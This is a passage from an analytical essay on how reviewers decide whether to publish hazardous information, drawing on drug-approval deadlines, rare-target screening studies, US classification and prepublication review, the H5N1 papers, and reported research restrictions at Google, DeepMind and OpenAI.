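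More adverse reactions do not prove that hurried approvals are bad on balance. If regulators are usually too strict, a hasty review could bring them closer to the right standard. Cohen and colleagues could not settle this because they could not measure how much patients gained from the drugs. Their lowest estimate is 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and Europe, but it assumes that the drug caused every extra reported death. Even if the FDA is too strict, there is no good reason to relax its standards just before Christmas. One remedy they propose is to review drugs approved in the rush again in January, before they go on sale.

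Regulators can also save time without rushing the final decision. The FDA's breakthrough designation, which Congress created in 2012, gives companies closer agency guidance while they test a promising drug for a serious disease. Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, found that the designation shortened clinical development by 23 per cent and detected no change in the drugs' later safety. Inexperienced companies benefited most, and trials became simpler. The time was saved in testing, before the final review, so this doesn't contradict the evidence on deadlines. The result suggests that a hazard reviewer who advises authors from the start of a project could save them time more safely than one who reads quickly at the end.

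### Missing what is rare

Even reviewers who are not in a hurry can miss hazards, because people are bad at noticing things they seldom see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools, in a task that imitated airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

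Training does not remove the tendency to miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that later experiments found it in both radiologists and airport security officers. In one, radiologists missed about 30 per cent of known cancers that researchers mixed into their normal work, where cancer is rare, compared with 12 per cent when half of the images showed cancer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game whose players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of bags, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15 per cent.

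*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were about as good at telling them from other objects, but they demanded much more evidence before reporting one. The average shift in this threshold was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, but the shifts were bigger in smaller studies, so journals may have favoured striking results. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

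Fleck and Mitroff showed in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that some of the misses are slips. People often answer "absent" too quickly, and misses fall sharply if they can correct the answer. A hazard reviewer who spends a day on a paper is unlikely to make that kind of mistake.

Feedback matters more for the comparison with hazard review. The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, because they were repeatedly told that nothing was there. Without feedback, the shift was smaller, and in sorting tasks it sometimes reversed. David Levari and colleagues found in 2018 that as clear examples of a category became rare, people began to include doubtful ones. In one of their experiments, volunteers judging proposals for scientific studies rejected more of the ambiguous ones as unethical proposals became rarer. That task is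 closer to hazard review than a search for tools is, and its result points towards overblocking.

### What this predicts for hazard reviewers

Nobody has tested this on hazard reviewers, so what follows is inference. A conference deadline resembles the FDA's in that everyone notices when a reviewer misses it, while the harm from a poor approval may never come to light. Authors who have to wait for the next conference lose months, and they will complain. We should expect approvals to bunch just before major deadlines. The late approvals should also come with fewer cuts or restrictions on code, because reviewers settle these last, as the FDA does with labels. A reviewer like the timid one in the earlier model would instead refuse any papers still undecided at the deadline.

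The effect of rarity is harder to predict. Reviewers who see a hundred harmless papers for each hazardous one may stop looking carefully, especially for unfamiliar kinds of hazard. But they seldom learn whether they were right, so they might instead become suspicious of papers that merely sound alarming. The same reviewer could make both errors, missing a dangerous detail in the appendix of a routine paper and refusing a harmless paper with a frightening title. This could happen because the reviewer has to search for the detail but only has to classify the title.

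Misses matter more when the hazard is graver. Suppose one paper in a hundred is harmful, and reviewers never flag a harmless one. If they miss 7 per cent of the harmful papers, a cleared paper has a 0.07 per cent chance of being harmful. If they miss 30 per cent, the chance is 0.3 per cent. Both are far below the fair threshold of 4.8 per cent from the earlier example, so the organisation should publish either way. But if the harm would be a thousand times the benefit, the fair threshold is about 0.1 per cent, and at the higher miss rate even a cleared paper would be too risky to publish.

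More reviewers may not solve the problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that a second searcher reduced misses in some experiments but not in others. In their own experiments, people found more of the rare targets when the researchers added known targets, but only if these resembled the real ones. If the same holds for hazard reviewers, seeded cases would help keep them alert only if the cases resembled real hazards.

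The deadline is easier to deal with. Conferences usually take months to choose papers, and many keep submissions confidential in the meantime. An organisation could let authors submit on time and finish the hazard review before anything becomes public. Cohen and colleagues propose something similar for drug regulators, who would re-examine in January the drugs they approved in December. This would work for papers only if the authors agreed not to post them online when they submitted them.

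## Records of people who review information: classifiers, manuscript boards and biosecurity panels

Unlike drug regulators, hazard reviewers decide what people may read, and governments have employed people to do this for decades. In the United States, officials classify documents as secret, boards at the intelligence agencies read former employees' books before publication, and advisers on biosecurity (protection against the deliberate misuse of biology) have read papers about dangerous viruses.

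### Penalties for classifying too little and too much

In 2021 about 1,500 American officials could make the initial decision to classify information. They had to judge that releasing it could reasonably be expected to harm national security. More than four million other people hold security clearances, and when they reuse classified information in a new document, they must mark that document as classified too, usually by following a written guide.

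Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice argued before a Senate committee that all the incentives for officials who classify information push towards secrecy (*Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, 2023). Officials who fail to protect information face harsh penalties, she said, while nobody has ever faced serious consequences for classifying it wrongly. Goitein campaigns against excessive secrecy, but official inquiries have made the same complaint since the 1950s. A Defense Department committee found in 1956 that superiors might severely criticise a subordinate for letting sensitive information out, but rarely for protecting it too much. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 observed that no one has to bear the long-term consequences of over-classifying.

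The written rules against overclassification have become stricter. President Nixon's order allowed a reprimand for repeated abuse. President Carter's added suspension and dismissal for officials who knowingly broke the rules, and the current order, from 2009, also covers negligence. But Goitein points out that agencies have no regular way to find out which employees overclassify.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, reviewed classification practices at 13 agencies in 2013 and 2016. *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), from their council, CIGIE, covers those reviews. No inspector reported that an agency had punished anyone for an improper classification decision or rewarded anyone for an accurate one. This supports Goitein's claim that officials aren't punished for classifying too much, but not the claim that they are punished for classifying too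 little, since the inspectors reported no penalties for that either. The prison sentences leakers receive are for disclosing secrets on purpose, which is different from honestly judging that a document doesn't need to be classified.

Officials may fear a penalty that agencies seldom impose. At the Department of Homeland Security, the officials inspectors interviewed knew they could lose their clearance or job if they failed in their duties. Fear of that penalty would matter even if nobody there had ever seen it imposed.

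Goitein also lists motives other than blame. Classifying a document makes it and its author look important, and keeps rival agencies and internal critics from reading it. It also saves time, because an official who decides not to classify a document must check it for sensitive content. Former officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense admitted that under pressure they had classified virtually all their drafts. They behaved like the timid reviewer in the earlier model, who refuses papers without reading them, but they may have acted more from lack of time than from timidity.

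Other officials classified information to protect their employer's reputation. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to classify documents on radiation experiments with human subjects if their release might turn public opinion against the commission or lead to lawsuits. The current classification order forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment. Erwin Griswold had argued the government's case against publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote that classifiers' main concern was embarrassment rather than national security.

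### What inspectors found in the files

Some officials have estimated far more overclassification than inspectors found when they checked actual files. A senior Reagan official thought that only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets, and a Defense Department official under George W. Bush put overclassification at half. Inspectors found that 23 of 220 documents were misclassified or overclassified at the Defense Department, one of 34 at the State Department, and none of 21 at the US Agency for International Development. The CIA told HuffPost (2014) that its own inspector general had found no overclassification in a sample of finished intelligence reports.

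The two groups were probably measuring different things. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* criticizes the Defense Department's inspectors for treating classification mainly as a matter of procedure. Suppose a guide tells staff to classify every document that mentions a certain radar, although the radar's specifications have been in magazines for years. An inspector who checks documents against the guide will find no errors, while an insider who knows about the magazines will call them all overclassified. An AI company could make the same mistake by checking its reviewers only against its own list of forbidden topics.

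Inspectors also often left over-classification out of the reviews required by the Reducing Over-Classification Act. Six of the 13 did not address it in 2013, and nine did not in 2016. The *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), from the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification, reports errors in 34 per cent of 161 documents. The errors it describes are faults in the markings, such as a missing list of sources, and reveal little about whether the contents needed protecting.

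At the State Department, the one over-classified document was a telegram that contained nothing secret. Its writer had not taken the compulsory training and had copied the markings from an earlier telegram. This was overblocking through inattention, with no sign that anybody feared blame. At the Environmental Protection Agency, inspectors questioned the classification of a scientific report because its text expressed doubt about whether releasing some of its data would threaten national security. Under the rules, officials should not classify information when in doubt. The inspectors were satisfied once the security office explained the threat, but an outsider without that explanation would probably have counted the classification as a mistake.

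In 2016, the Energy Department's inspectors rated under-classification as a "critical" error and over-classification as a less serious "major" one. Among 232 documents and emails, they found no critical errors and 17 major ones, some of which were incorrect declassification instructions. The imbalance fits the theory that blame pushes officials towards secrecy, but it could also arise if fair officials thought a leak would do far more harm than unnecessary classification.

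### How often the appeals panel overturned agencies

A better test is to have someone else decide the same case again. Anyone can ask an agency to declassify a particular document, and can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which President Clinton created in 1995. Its members come from the National Security Council, the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The CIA also takes part when the documents are its own. Most members work for bodies that keep secrets themselves, so they seem unlikely to release documents lightly.

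They have nevertheless overturned agencies, at least in part, about three-quarters of the time. According to the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019), the panel decided on 3,168 documents between 1996 and 2019. It released 998 in full and 1,367 in part, and left the remaining 803 as they were. The table adds recent fiscal years, with 2017 figures from Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) and 2024 figures from ISOO.

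| Fiscal year | Appeals decided | Documents released in full | Released in part | Kept as they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50 | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| 2018 | 37 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| 2019 | 24 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| 2024 | 14 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

The share of documents that the panel left alone rose from 7 to 47 per cent in two years. Agencies' judgment is unlikely to have improved so fast. The panel decides few appeals, and it tends to treat documents in the same appeal the same way. In 2024 a single appeal, about military intelligence on Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War, supplied 18 of the 33 documents. The middle column is also hard to interpret, because "in part" can mean that the panel released one sentence or everything except one name.

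### Why appealed documents are unusual

A few researchers file most appeals, so the appeals do not show that three-quarters of American secrets are unjustified. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) counted 1,195 pending appeals and found that three researchers had filed 820 of them. Most of the other frequent appellants were also historians or authors. Few journalists appeal, because a decision often takes more than ten years.

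Historians who appeal know their subjects, and their choice of documents affects how often the panel overturns the agency. Suppose an agency withholds 1,000 documents, 100 of them wrongly. A historian who knows what other archives have released appeals against 40, and 30 of those turn out to be wrongly withheld. The panel would overturn the agency 75 per cent of the time, although only 10 per cent of all 1,000 documents were wrongly withheld. The bias could also run the other way, if historians concentrate on the most sensitive episodes and don't challenge thousands of trivial secrets.

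Success rates differ between appellants. From 2015 to 2019, the panel released at least part of 227 of the 244 documents it reviewed for Peter Pesavento, a historian, but only 66 of 95 for William Burr of the National Security Archive, a private research group. Both are on the panel's list of the three people who received most, so neither is typical.

Many appeals don't challenge a refusal. A requester may also go to the panel if the agency has not answered within a year, and LLRX says that agencies rarely answer in that time. "Overturned" is too strong a word for these cases, because the agency never made a decision. The documents are also old. In 2024 the panel released papers on American involvement in Laos in 1961 that had been entirely secret. Their release 63 years later does not prove that they should have been public in 1961, or even in 1990.

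The panel then chooses which appeals to hear first, favouring the oldest, those from first-time appellants and those that raise issues it has not considered before. Nobody appeals against a release, so the panel's record contains no information about documents that agencies should have kept secret. Even a random sample of refusals would measure only how often agencies wrongly withhold documents.

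The panel's caseload is also tiny compared with the number of secrets. The panel decided 50 appeals in 2017. For the same year, Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* reports 58,501 original decisions to classify and 49 million markings of documents that reused secret information. The government has published no totals since, because agencies' counts were so unreliable.

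The appeals show that agencies continue to withhold many documents that other security officials, reviewing the same pages, are willing to release, but they don't show how common this is.

Appeals to the panel can do little to change classifiers' behaviour. ISOO reports that about 1,200 were waiting in 2024. At 14 decisions a year the panel would need more than 80 years to decide them all, though it also closed 44 that year without a decision. About 400 of the appeals that LLRX examined were waiting for agencies to send the records, a few of them since 2011. In Leaver's model, officials give way to people who can embarrass them with a complaint, but a complaint that succeeds after 15 years will embarrass hardly anyone. The panel does not publish reasons for its rulings, and LLRX finds that agencies do not treat them as precedents. The National Archives had tried to improve this in 2019 by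 instructing reviewers, in new guides, to take account of information the panel had already released.

People inside the government could complain much sooner, because cleared staff may challenge a classification they think is wrong, and the rules encourage them to. In a Defense Department survey of 1,988 people who mark documents, 83 per cent knew this, but only 135 had ever challenged a classification, and some of those had only asked for clarification. The panel received one such challenge in 2024 and sided with the National Security Agency.

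### Books by former officials

Unlike historians who request a file without knowing what is in it, former officials who write books know exactly what the reviewers have cut, because they wrote it. Staff at the CIA and other intelligence agencies sign agreements to submit such writing for review, in many cases for the rest of their lives, so that the agency can remove classified information before publication.

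The Supreme Court upheld these agreements in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a memoir of the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information, and still won all his profits from it. An author who skips review can therefore lose all the profits from a harmless book, while a reviewer who delays such a book for months faces no comparable penalty.

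Five former officials challenged the whole prepublication review system in 2019. One of them, Mark Fallon, a former Navy investigator who had written about the torture of prisoners, said his review took more than seven months and ended in 113 cuts, some to material that was already public. Another, the former CIA analyst Melvin Goodman, said his took 11 months. According to Justia's *Civil Rights Opinion Summaries*, the five argued that the agencies did not tell authors clearly what to submit, gave officials sweeping discretion and lacked the safeguards that a system of censorship needs.

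They lost in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), where the Fourth Circuit ruled that the agencies' rules were "reasonable" measures to protect sensitive information and were clear enough about what authors must submit and what reviewers may remove. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. The ruling allows agencies to run such a system, but because the courts dismissed the suit at an early stage, no judge examined how well they run it or whether Fallon's 113 cuts were justified.

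The agencies have a serious defence. An author may not realise that a harmless-looking detail would expose a source when combined with something an adversary already knows, while the agency can check with the people who run that source. Foreign services may also stop sharing secrets if they think that former American officials publish what they like. And the authors agreed to the review in return for access to secrets. An AI company could say much the same about an employee who knows one part of a project. These arguments justify having a review, but they don't explain why it should take 11 months or why reviewers should remove what newspapers have already printed.

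Senior officials can also overrule a reviewer who wants to release something. John Bolton, a former national security adviser, submitted a memoir critical of President Trump for review at the end of 2019. Ellen Knight, a career official whom the National Archives had listed as a member of the appeals panel, spent months working out changes with him. In April 2020 she concluded that the book no longer contained classified information. Michael Ellis, a political appointee, then reviewed it and found that it did. Knight's lawyer later told the court that White House officials had pressed her to support their case against the book.

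The officials may have used the security review to protect a reputation, but they may also have had a good reason to object to Bolton's book. The judge who heard the government's suit read the disputed passages in private and thought Bolton had probably disclosed classified information.

### The bird-flu papers

Biologists normally publish their work, and officials usually have no power to stop them. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin separately altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice.

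In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members thought that a pandemic started by accident or on purpose could be catastrophic, and that most readers did not need those details. The board could only advise, but the American government had paid for the research and the journals took the advice seriously.

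Many flu researchers objected that laboratories tracking the virus in poultry needed to know which mutations to look for. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together a group of 22 people in Geneva, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. The group favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further clarification. It explained that the revised papers did not seem to contain information that would immediately enable someone to do harm, and that new evidence suggested knowing the mutations could help surveillance. Fouchier had also made clear that ferrets which caught his virus through the air had not died of it. In its first recommendation, the board had assumed that officials could send the missing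 details privately to scientists who needed them, but the officials had found no workable way to do so. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. If the harm would be a thousand times the benefit, the fair threshold from the earlier model is about 0.1 per cent. A reviewer might have put the risk at 0.5 per cent in December and, after learning that the virus was less deadly than it had seemed, at 0.05 per cent in March. That reviewer should have refused publication the first time and approved it the second. Six members evidently were not persuaded about Fouchier's paper. One of them, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers for the March meeting to produce the result they got. He was on the losing side, but his complaint deserves weight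 because the people who most wanted publication were also the leading experts on the virus.

No one is known to have misused either paper, but because such misuse is so rare, this is only weak evidence that publishing was right. A smaller case gives better evidence about a decision to withhold. In 2013 a California laboratory reported what it believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the finding without the genetic sequence. Government scientists later tested the toxin and found that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The sequence had been withheld for a mistaken reason, and its absence had made it harder for other laboratories to discover the mistake.

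### What journals screened and refused

Leading journals agreed in 2003 that editors should change or refuse a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefit to society. They have hardly ever refused a paper for that reason. In a survey that Jan van Aken and Iris Hunger published in 2009, editors reported about 74,000 biology submissions over several years. They had flagged 28 as possible security concerns, or roughly one in 2,600, and refused none on those grounds.

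One reading is that few papers are dangerous. Biologists choose their own projects, most of which have nothing to do with weapons, and someone with an alarming result may never submit it. The other is that few editors looked hard. When David Resnik and colleagues surveyed biomedical journals in 2011, 155 replied, and fewer than 8 per cent had a written policy on research that someone could misuse. Fewer than 6 per cent had reviewed any such research in the previous five years. A heart surgery journal has little need for a policy, but a hazardous paper could reach one of the many journals where nobody was looking for it.

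The count of zero refusals is less informative than it seems. If each flagged paper had a one-in-ten chance of refusal, editors would still refuse none out of 28 about 5 per cent of the time. The count also leaves out papers that editors published with something removed, as with the botulinum sequence. Above all, no one checked how many of the 73,972 unflagged papers were hazardous, which we would need to know to tell whether the papers were safe or the editors were careless.

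### Who could complain in time

Classifiers, manuscript boards and the biosecurity board differ in how soon anyone could object to a refusal. Historians learn of a classifier's mistake decades later, if at all. A former official knows at once which passages a manuscript board has cut, but cannot print them to show that the cuts were unjustified, and loses months of sales by contesting them. Fouchier and Kawaoka could object while the biosecurity board's decision was still open. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, so other scientists knew roughly what the board wanted to withhold and could explain why they needed it. Security experts argued just as publicly for withholding the details.

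The decisions mostly fit these differences. Nearly every inquiry has concluded that classifiers keep far too much secret, manuscript boards cut more than authors think necessary, and the bird-flu papers were published in full. Journal editors, who hear from disappointed authors every week and almost never from a victim, reject almost no papers as too dangerous to publish.

But custom would predict the same pattern, because governments keep information secret unless someone approves its release, while biologists publish unless someone objects. The hazards also differ, since a spy's name is useful mainly to an enemy, while a list of mutations may also help people who make vaccines. Three American systems are too few to separate these explanations. The Bolton and bird-flu cases suggest that the people above a reviewer matter as much as the people who complain. White House officials wanted Bolton's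 book stopped, and by Osterholm's account the officials who arranged the March meeting wanted the papers published. In both cases, the later decision matched what those officials reportedly wanted.

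## Cases from AI companies: when reputation enters the review

White House officials may have wanted Bolton's book stopped because it embarrassed the president. AI companies risk a similar conflict of interest when they give communications, legal and policy staff a say over research papers. These staff may care about public safety as much as any scientist does, but their job is to deal with journalists, lawsuits and governments, so they are the first to face trouble when a paper makes the company look bad.

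### What each department stands to lose

An embarrassing paper can hurt a company within days. Reporters quote it, rivals' salespeople share it, and plaintiffs suing the company may cite it in court. A method that can be misused hurts the company only if someone traces the misuse back to the paper, which may take years or never happen. A reviewer who counts only the company's losses can therefore block a harmless paper and approve a dangerous one.

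Suppose one paper shows that the company's chatbot often gives wrong medical advice. Nobody can misuse the paper, and it would bring the public a benefit of 1. It has a 90 per cent chance of attracting bad press, which would cost the company 10. Another paper presents an impressive way to imitate voices. It has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, with the same harm of 20 and benefit of 1 as in the earlier model. It earns the company admiration worth 2 either way. If criminals do use the method, investigators have a 2 per cent chance of tracing it to the paper, which would cost the company 50. (These figures are again invented.)

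| Paper | Expected value to the public | Expected value to the company | Fair decision | Decision that suits the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of medical advice | +1 | −9 | Publish | Block |
| Voice imitation | −3.2 | +1.8 | Block | Publish |

The company would lose by publishing the voice paper only if the chance of tracing the misuse rose above 20 per cent.

If every reviewer must agree, a communications officer can block the medical paper alone but can't get the voice paper published over a scientist's objection. A preference for impressive work does damage only if nobody else examines the hazard or the scientists give in to excited managers. Adding communications staff to a panel should therefore mainly lead to more wrongful blocks and more cuts.

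Communications staff do more than promote their employer. Amanda Carl Pratt, who oversees corporate and strategic communications at Google DeepMind, told Axios' *Communicator Spotlight* (2025) that she wants to help people understand artificial general intelligence and that industry hype keeps her up at night. But her team also has to explain how DeepMind is competing in the AI race. Dex Hunter-Torricke, who used to run communications there, told TIME in early 2026 that he had "only told half the story" about AI, though he was talking about public messaging rather than refusing papers. DeepMind replied that it had always given a balanced account of risks and benefits. Hunter-Torricke was launching a nonprofit and considering a run for parliament, so the admission was also useful publicity.

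DeepMind has openly distanced itself from an alarming paper at least once. Vice reported that the company asked it to remove DeepMind's name from an article about a paper in which researchers said AI could end humanity. DeepMind said the paper listed it by mistake, because its employee Marcus Hutter had contributed only in his university post. The company may just have been correcting an error, and the paper still appeared.

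### Google's "sensitive topics" review

In 2020 Google began asking researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before working on certain subjects. Reuters revealed this that December, in an article that Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Three employees said the policy had started in June. The policy added to the standard review, which checked papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets.

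The best evidence for the policy is Google's own internal webpages. They listed dozens of sensitive topics, including face analysis, the oil industry, China, Israel, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's services. According to one page, seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". So Google stated in writing that reputation was a ground for review, alongside ethics and law. Some of the topics can involve real hazards. For example, a government could use better face analysis to track dissidents. It is much harder to see how a study of bias in Google's search results would help anyone do harm.

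Internal correspondence shows that, shortly before the company published a paper on content recommendation systems, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that they need not hide from the real challenges. In a later message, a researcher said that the authors had removed all references to Google products. Reuters saw a draft that named YouTube and raised concerns about disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version says that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. Outsiders can rarely compare a paper before and after review, as Reuters could here, but the comparison doesn't prove that the manager's message caused every change.

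The evidence on two other papers comes partly from unnamed people. One source said one paper's authors had softened a remark about mistakes in Google Translate at the reviewers' request. The other paper showed that an AI system could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Correspondence shows that its authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. A person familiar with the matter said a draft had described how such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law, and that the authors removed this after the review. Google then published the paper.

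This is the nearest real case to the invented pair of papers. The passage about the company's legal position was removed, although it would teach nothing to someone who wants to steal personal data. The demonstration that models leak such data was published, although it might teach that person something. Publishing it may well have been right, because developers need to know about a leak before they can fix it. The lawyers may also have had a fair point, since computer scientists are not experts on European privacy law and a court might treat their opinion as an admission by Google.

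Google declined to comment to Reuters. Jeff Dean had said earlier that month that the company supported research on AI ethics and was improving its reviews, because too many checks could become cumbersome. He also said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. That is good evidence that the company didn't suppress the whole subject, but we can't tell from it how many of those papers had an awkward paragraph removed.

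Four staff researchers told Reuters that they believed Google was starting to interfere with important studies of harm. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethics team with Timnit Gebru, said on the record that refusing qualified researchers permission to publish, for reasons good peer review would not accept, was becoming a serious problem of censorship. Her standard would also rule out hazard review, because a hazard reviewer sometimes has to refuse a paper whose science is excellent. A better, narrower objection is that Google's edits removed criticism that could not have helped anyone cause harm.

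### DeepMind's tighter vetting

The Financial Times interviewed seven current and former research scientists for its April 2025 report on DeepMind's tougher vetting and six-month embargo. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report. Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit, or papers that made its Gemini model look worse than others. Two people said that authors often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine DeepMind now publishing anything like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

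ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind acknowledged changing its policy. But the claims about which papers it refused, and why, come from the researchers, some of whom had left in frustration.

DeepMind's main reason for restricting research was competition, according to the scientists' account in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). A fixed-length embargo fits that explanation, because a six-month head start is valuable in a fast-moving market. It would do less to prevent misuse, since a dangerous method is usually about as dangerous six months later unless someone has built defences in the meantime.

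Competition cannot explain everything the researchers described. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models as well as results in which Google's own models did worse. A company that cared only about beating its rivals would want to publish their weaknesses. According to ITdaily, DeepMind blocked some papers on flaws in other companies' systems because it didn't want to appear "hostile", which is a concern about reputation, or perhaps about retaliation.

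A hazard reviewer could also have delayed those papers, because attackers might exploit a flaw before its maker repairs it. But that reason no longer applies once the maker has had time to fix the flaw, whereas a paper can look hostile for as long as the two companies compete. If DeepMind withheld such a paper after a repair, other developers with the same flaw would have missed a warning. We don't know from the reports how long these papers stayed blocked, so we can't tell which concern kept them from being published.

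One researcher called being unable to publish a "career killer". In the earlier models, loud complaints from authors push a reviewer towards approval, but complaints protect authors only when the people who hear them want to keep the authors happy. At DeepMind, authors complained and some left, yet the company still tightened its rules, presumably because its managers cared more about secrecy than about keeping those researchers.

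### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish unfavourable findings from its economic research team, which studies how AI affects work. CleanTechnica (2025) attributes this claim to four sources close to the situation. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, had left in September, and at least one colleague had also left in recent months. eWeek reports that, according to WIRED's sources, Cunningham's farewell message described a tension between doing real research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

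Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in an internal memo shortly after Cunningham left that the company should "build solutions" and not just publish research on "hard subjects". It is reasonable to ask a company whose products may cost people their jobs to do something about it, but the company can do that and still publish its research. Governments and unions would also need the findings to prepare for job losses.

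This evidence of suppression is weaker than Reuters' evidence about Google, because outsiders have no draft to compare with a published version. OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope. If the sources are right, though, OpenAI suppressed the research to protect its reputation, since a forecast of job losses would not help criminals.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who made his name in political damage control. Chatterji's team published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. The finding may be accurate, but readers can still get a false picture if the company publishes accurate papers selectively. Suppose the team completes ten studies with good news for the company and ten with bad. If the company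 publishes nine of the favourable studies and three of the unfavourable ones, 75 per cent of the published studies are favourable, compared with half of those completed.

Google made a similar change in 2026. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that the company was moving its AI responsibility team, about 90 people, out of DeepMind and into global affairs. Critics feared that the team would lose independence and access to the technology. A reporting line determines whose good opinion a researcher or reviewer needs for promotion, and in Leaver's model of officials who avoid criticism, that is enough to bias the less able ones. It doesn't prove that anyone has interfered with a paper.

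OpenAI could also have slowed its researchers without wanting to hide anything. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024. In a public post quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that OpenAI was so prominent, and its publications were reviewed from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. According to Fortune (2024), the company was disbanding his team, which had included a group working on economic research. Having many reviewers could block papers even if none of the reviewers were hostile. If six people must approve a paper and each independently approves 90 per cent of papers, only 53 per cent get through.

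### The non-disparagement dispute

Companies can also control what researchers say after they leave. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some DeepMind employees in London had contracts that forbade them to criticise Google, even after leaving. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) notes that the newspaper had reviewed one such contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. The contract is good evidence that the clause exists, but it doesn't show how many people the clause covers. The dispute gained momentum after Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind research engineer, told the BBC why she opposed Google's military work.

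*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that, according to the two staff members, dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause. Google says that it doesn't enforce the restriction against former employees and has always encouraged open dialogue about safety. It has dropped the clause from new contracts but, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, not from existing ones. One of the employees replied that a clause nobody can enforce must be there to intimidate people, though Google may just not have got round to removing it. Either way, a researcher who considers speaking out has to trust that future managers won't start enforcing the clause.

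The clause protects reputation, since it forbids criticism whether or not the criticism reveals a secret. It can silence the people most likely to know when a reviewer has made a mistake, though it doesn't decide which papers DeepMind publishes. Wrongful blocks are even less visible when authors can't complain. If this halved the chance that anyone learned of such a block, the timid reviewer in the earlier model would start refusing papers at a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm instead of 1 in 500. An employee who thinks the company has published something dangerous may also keep quiet. The clause can therefore shield reviewers from blame for both kinds of mistake, which leaves them less reason to read carefully.

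Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* cites a May 2024 Vox report that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing all the shares they had already earned. The practice had gone on for years and came to light because a departing researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and told Vox about it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the company would change its exit paperwork.

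### Other companies

At Meta, the additional review reported by The Information had more to do with competition than with embarrassment.

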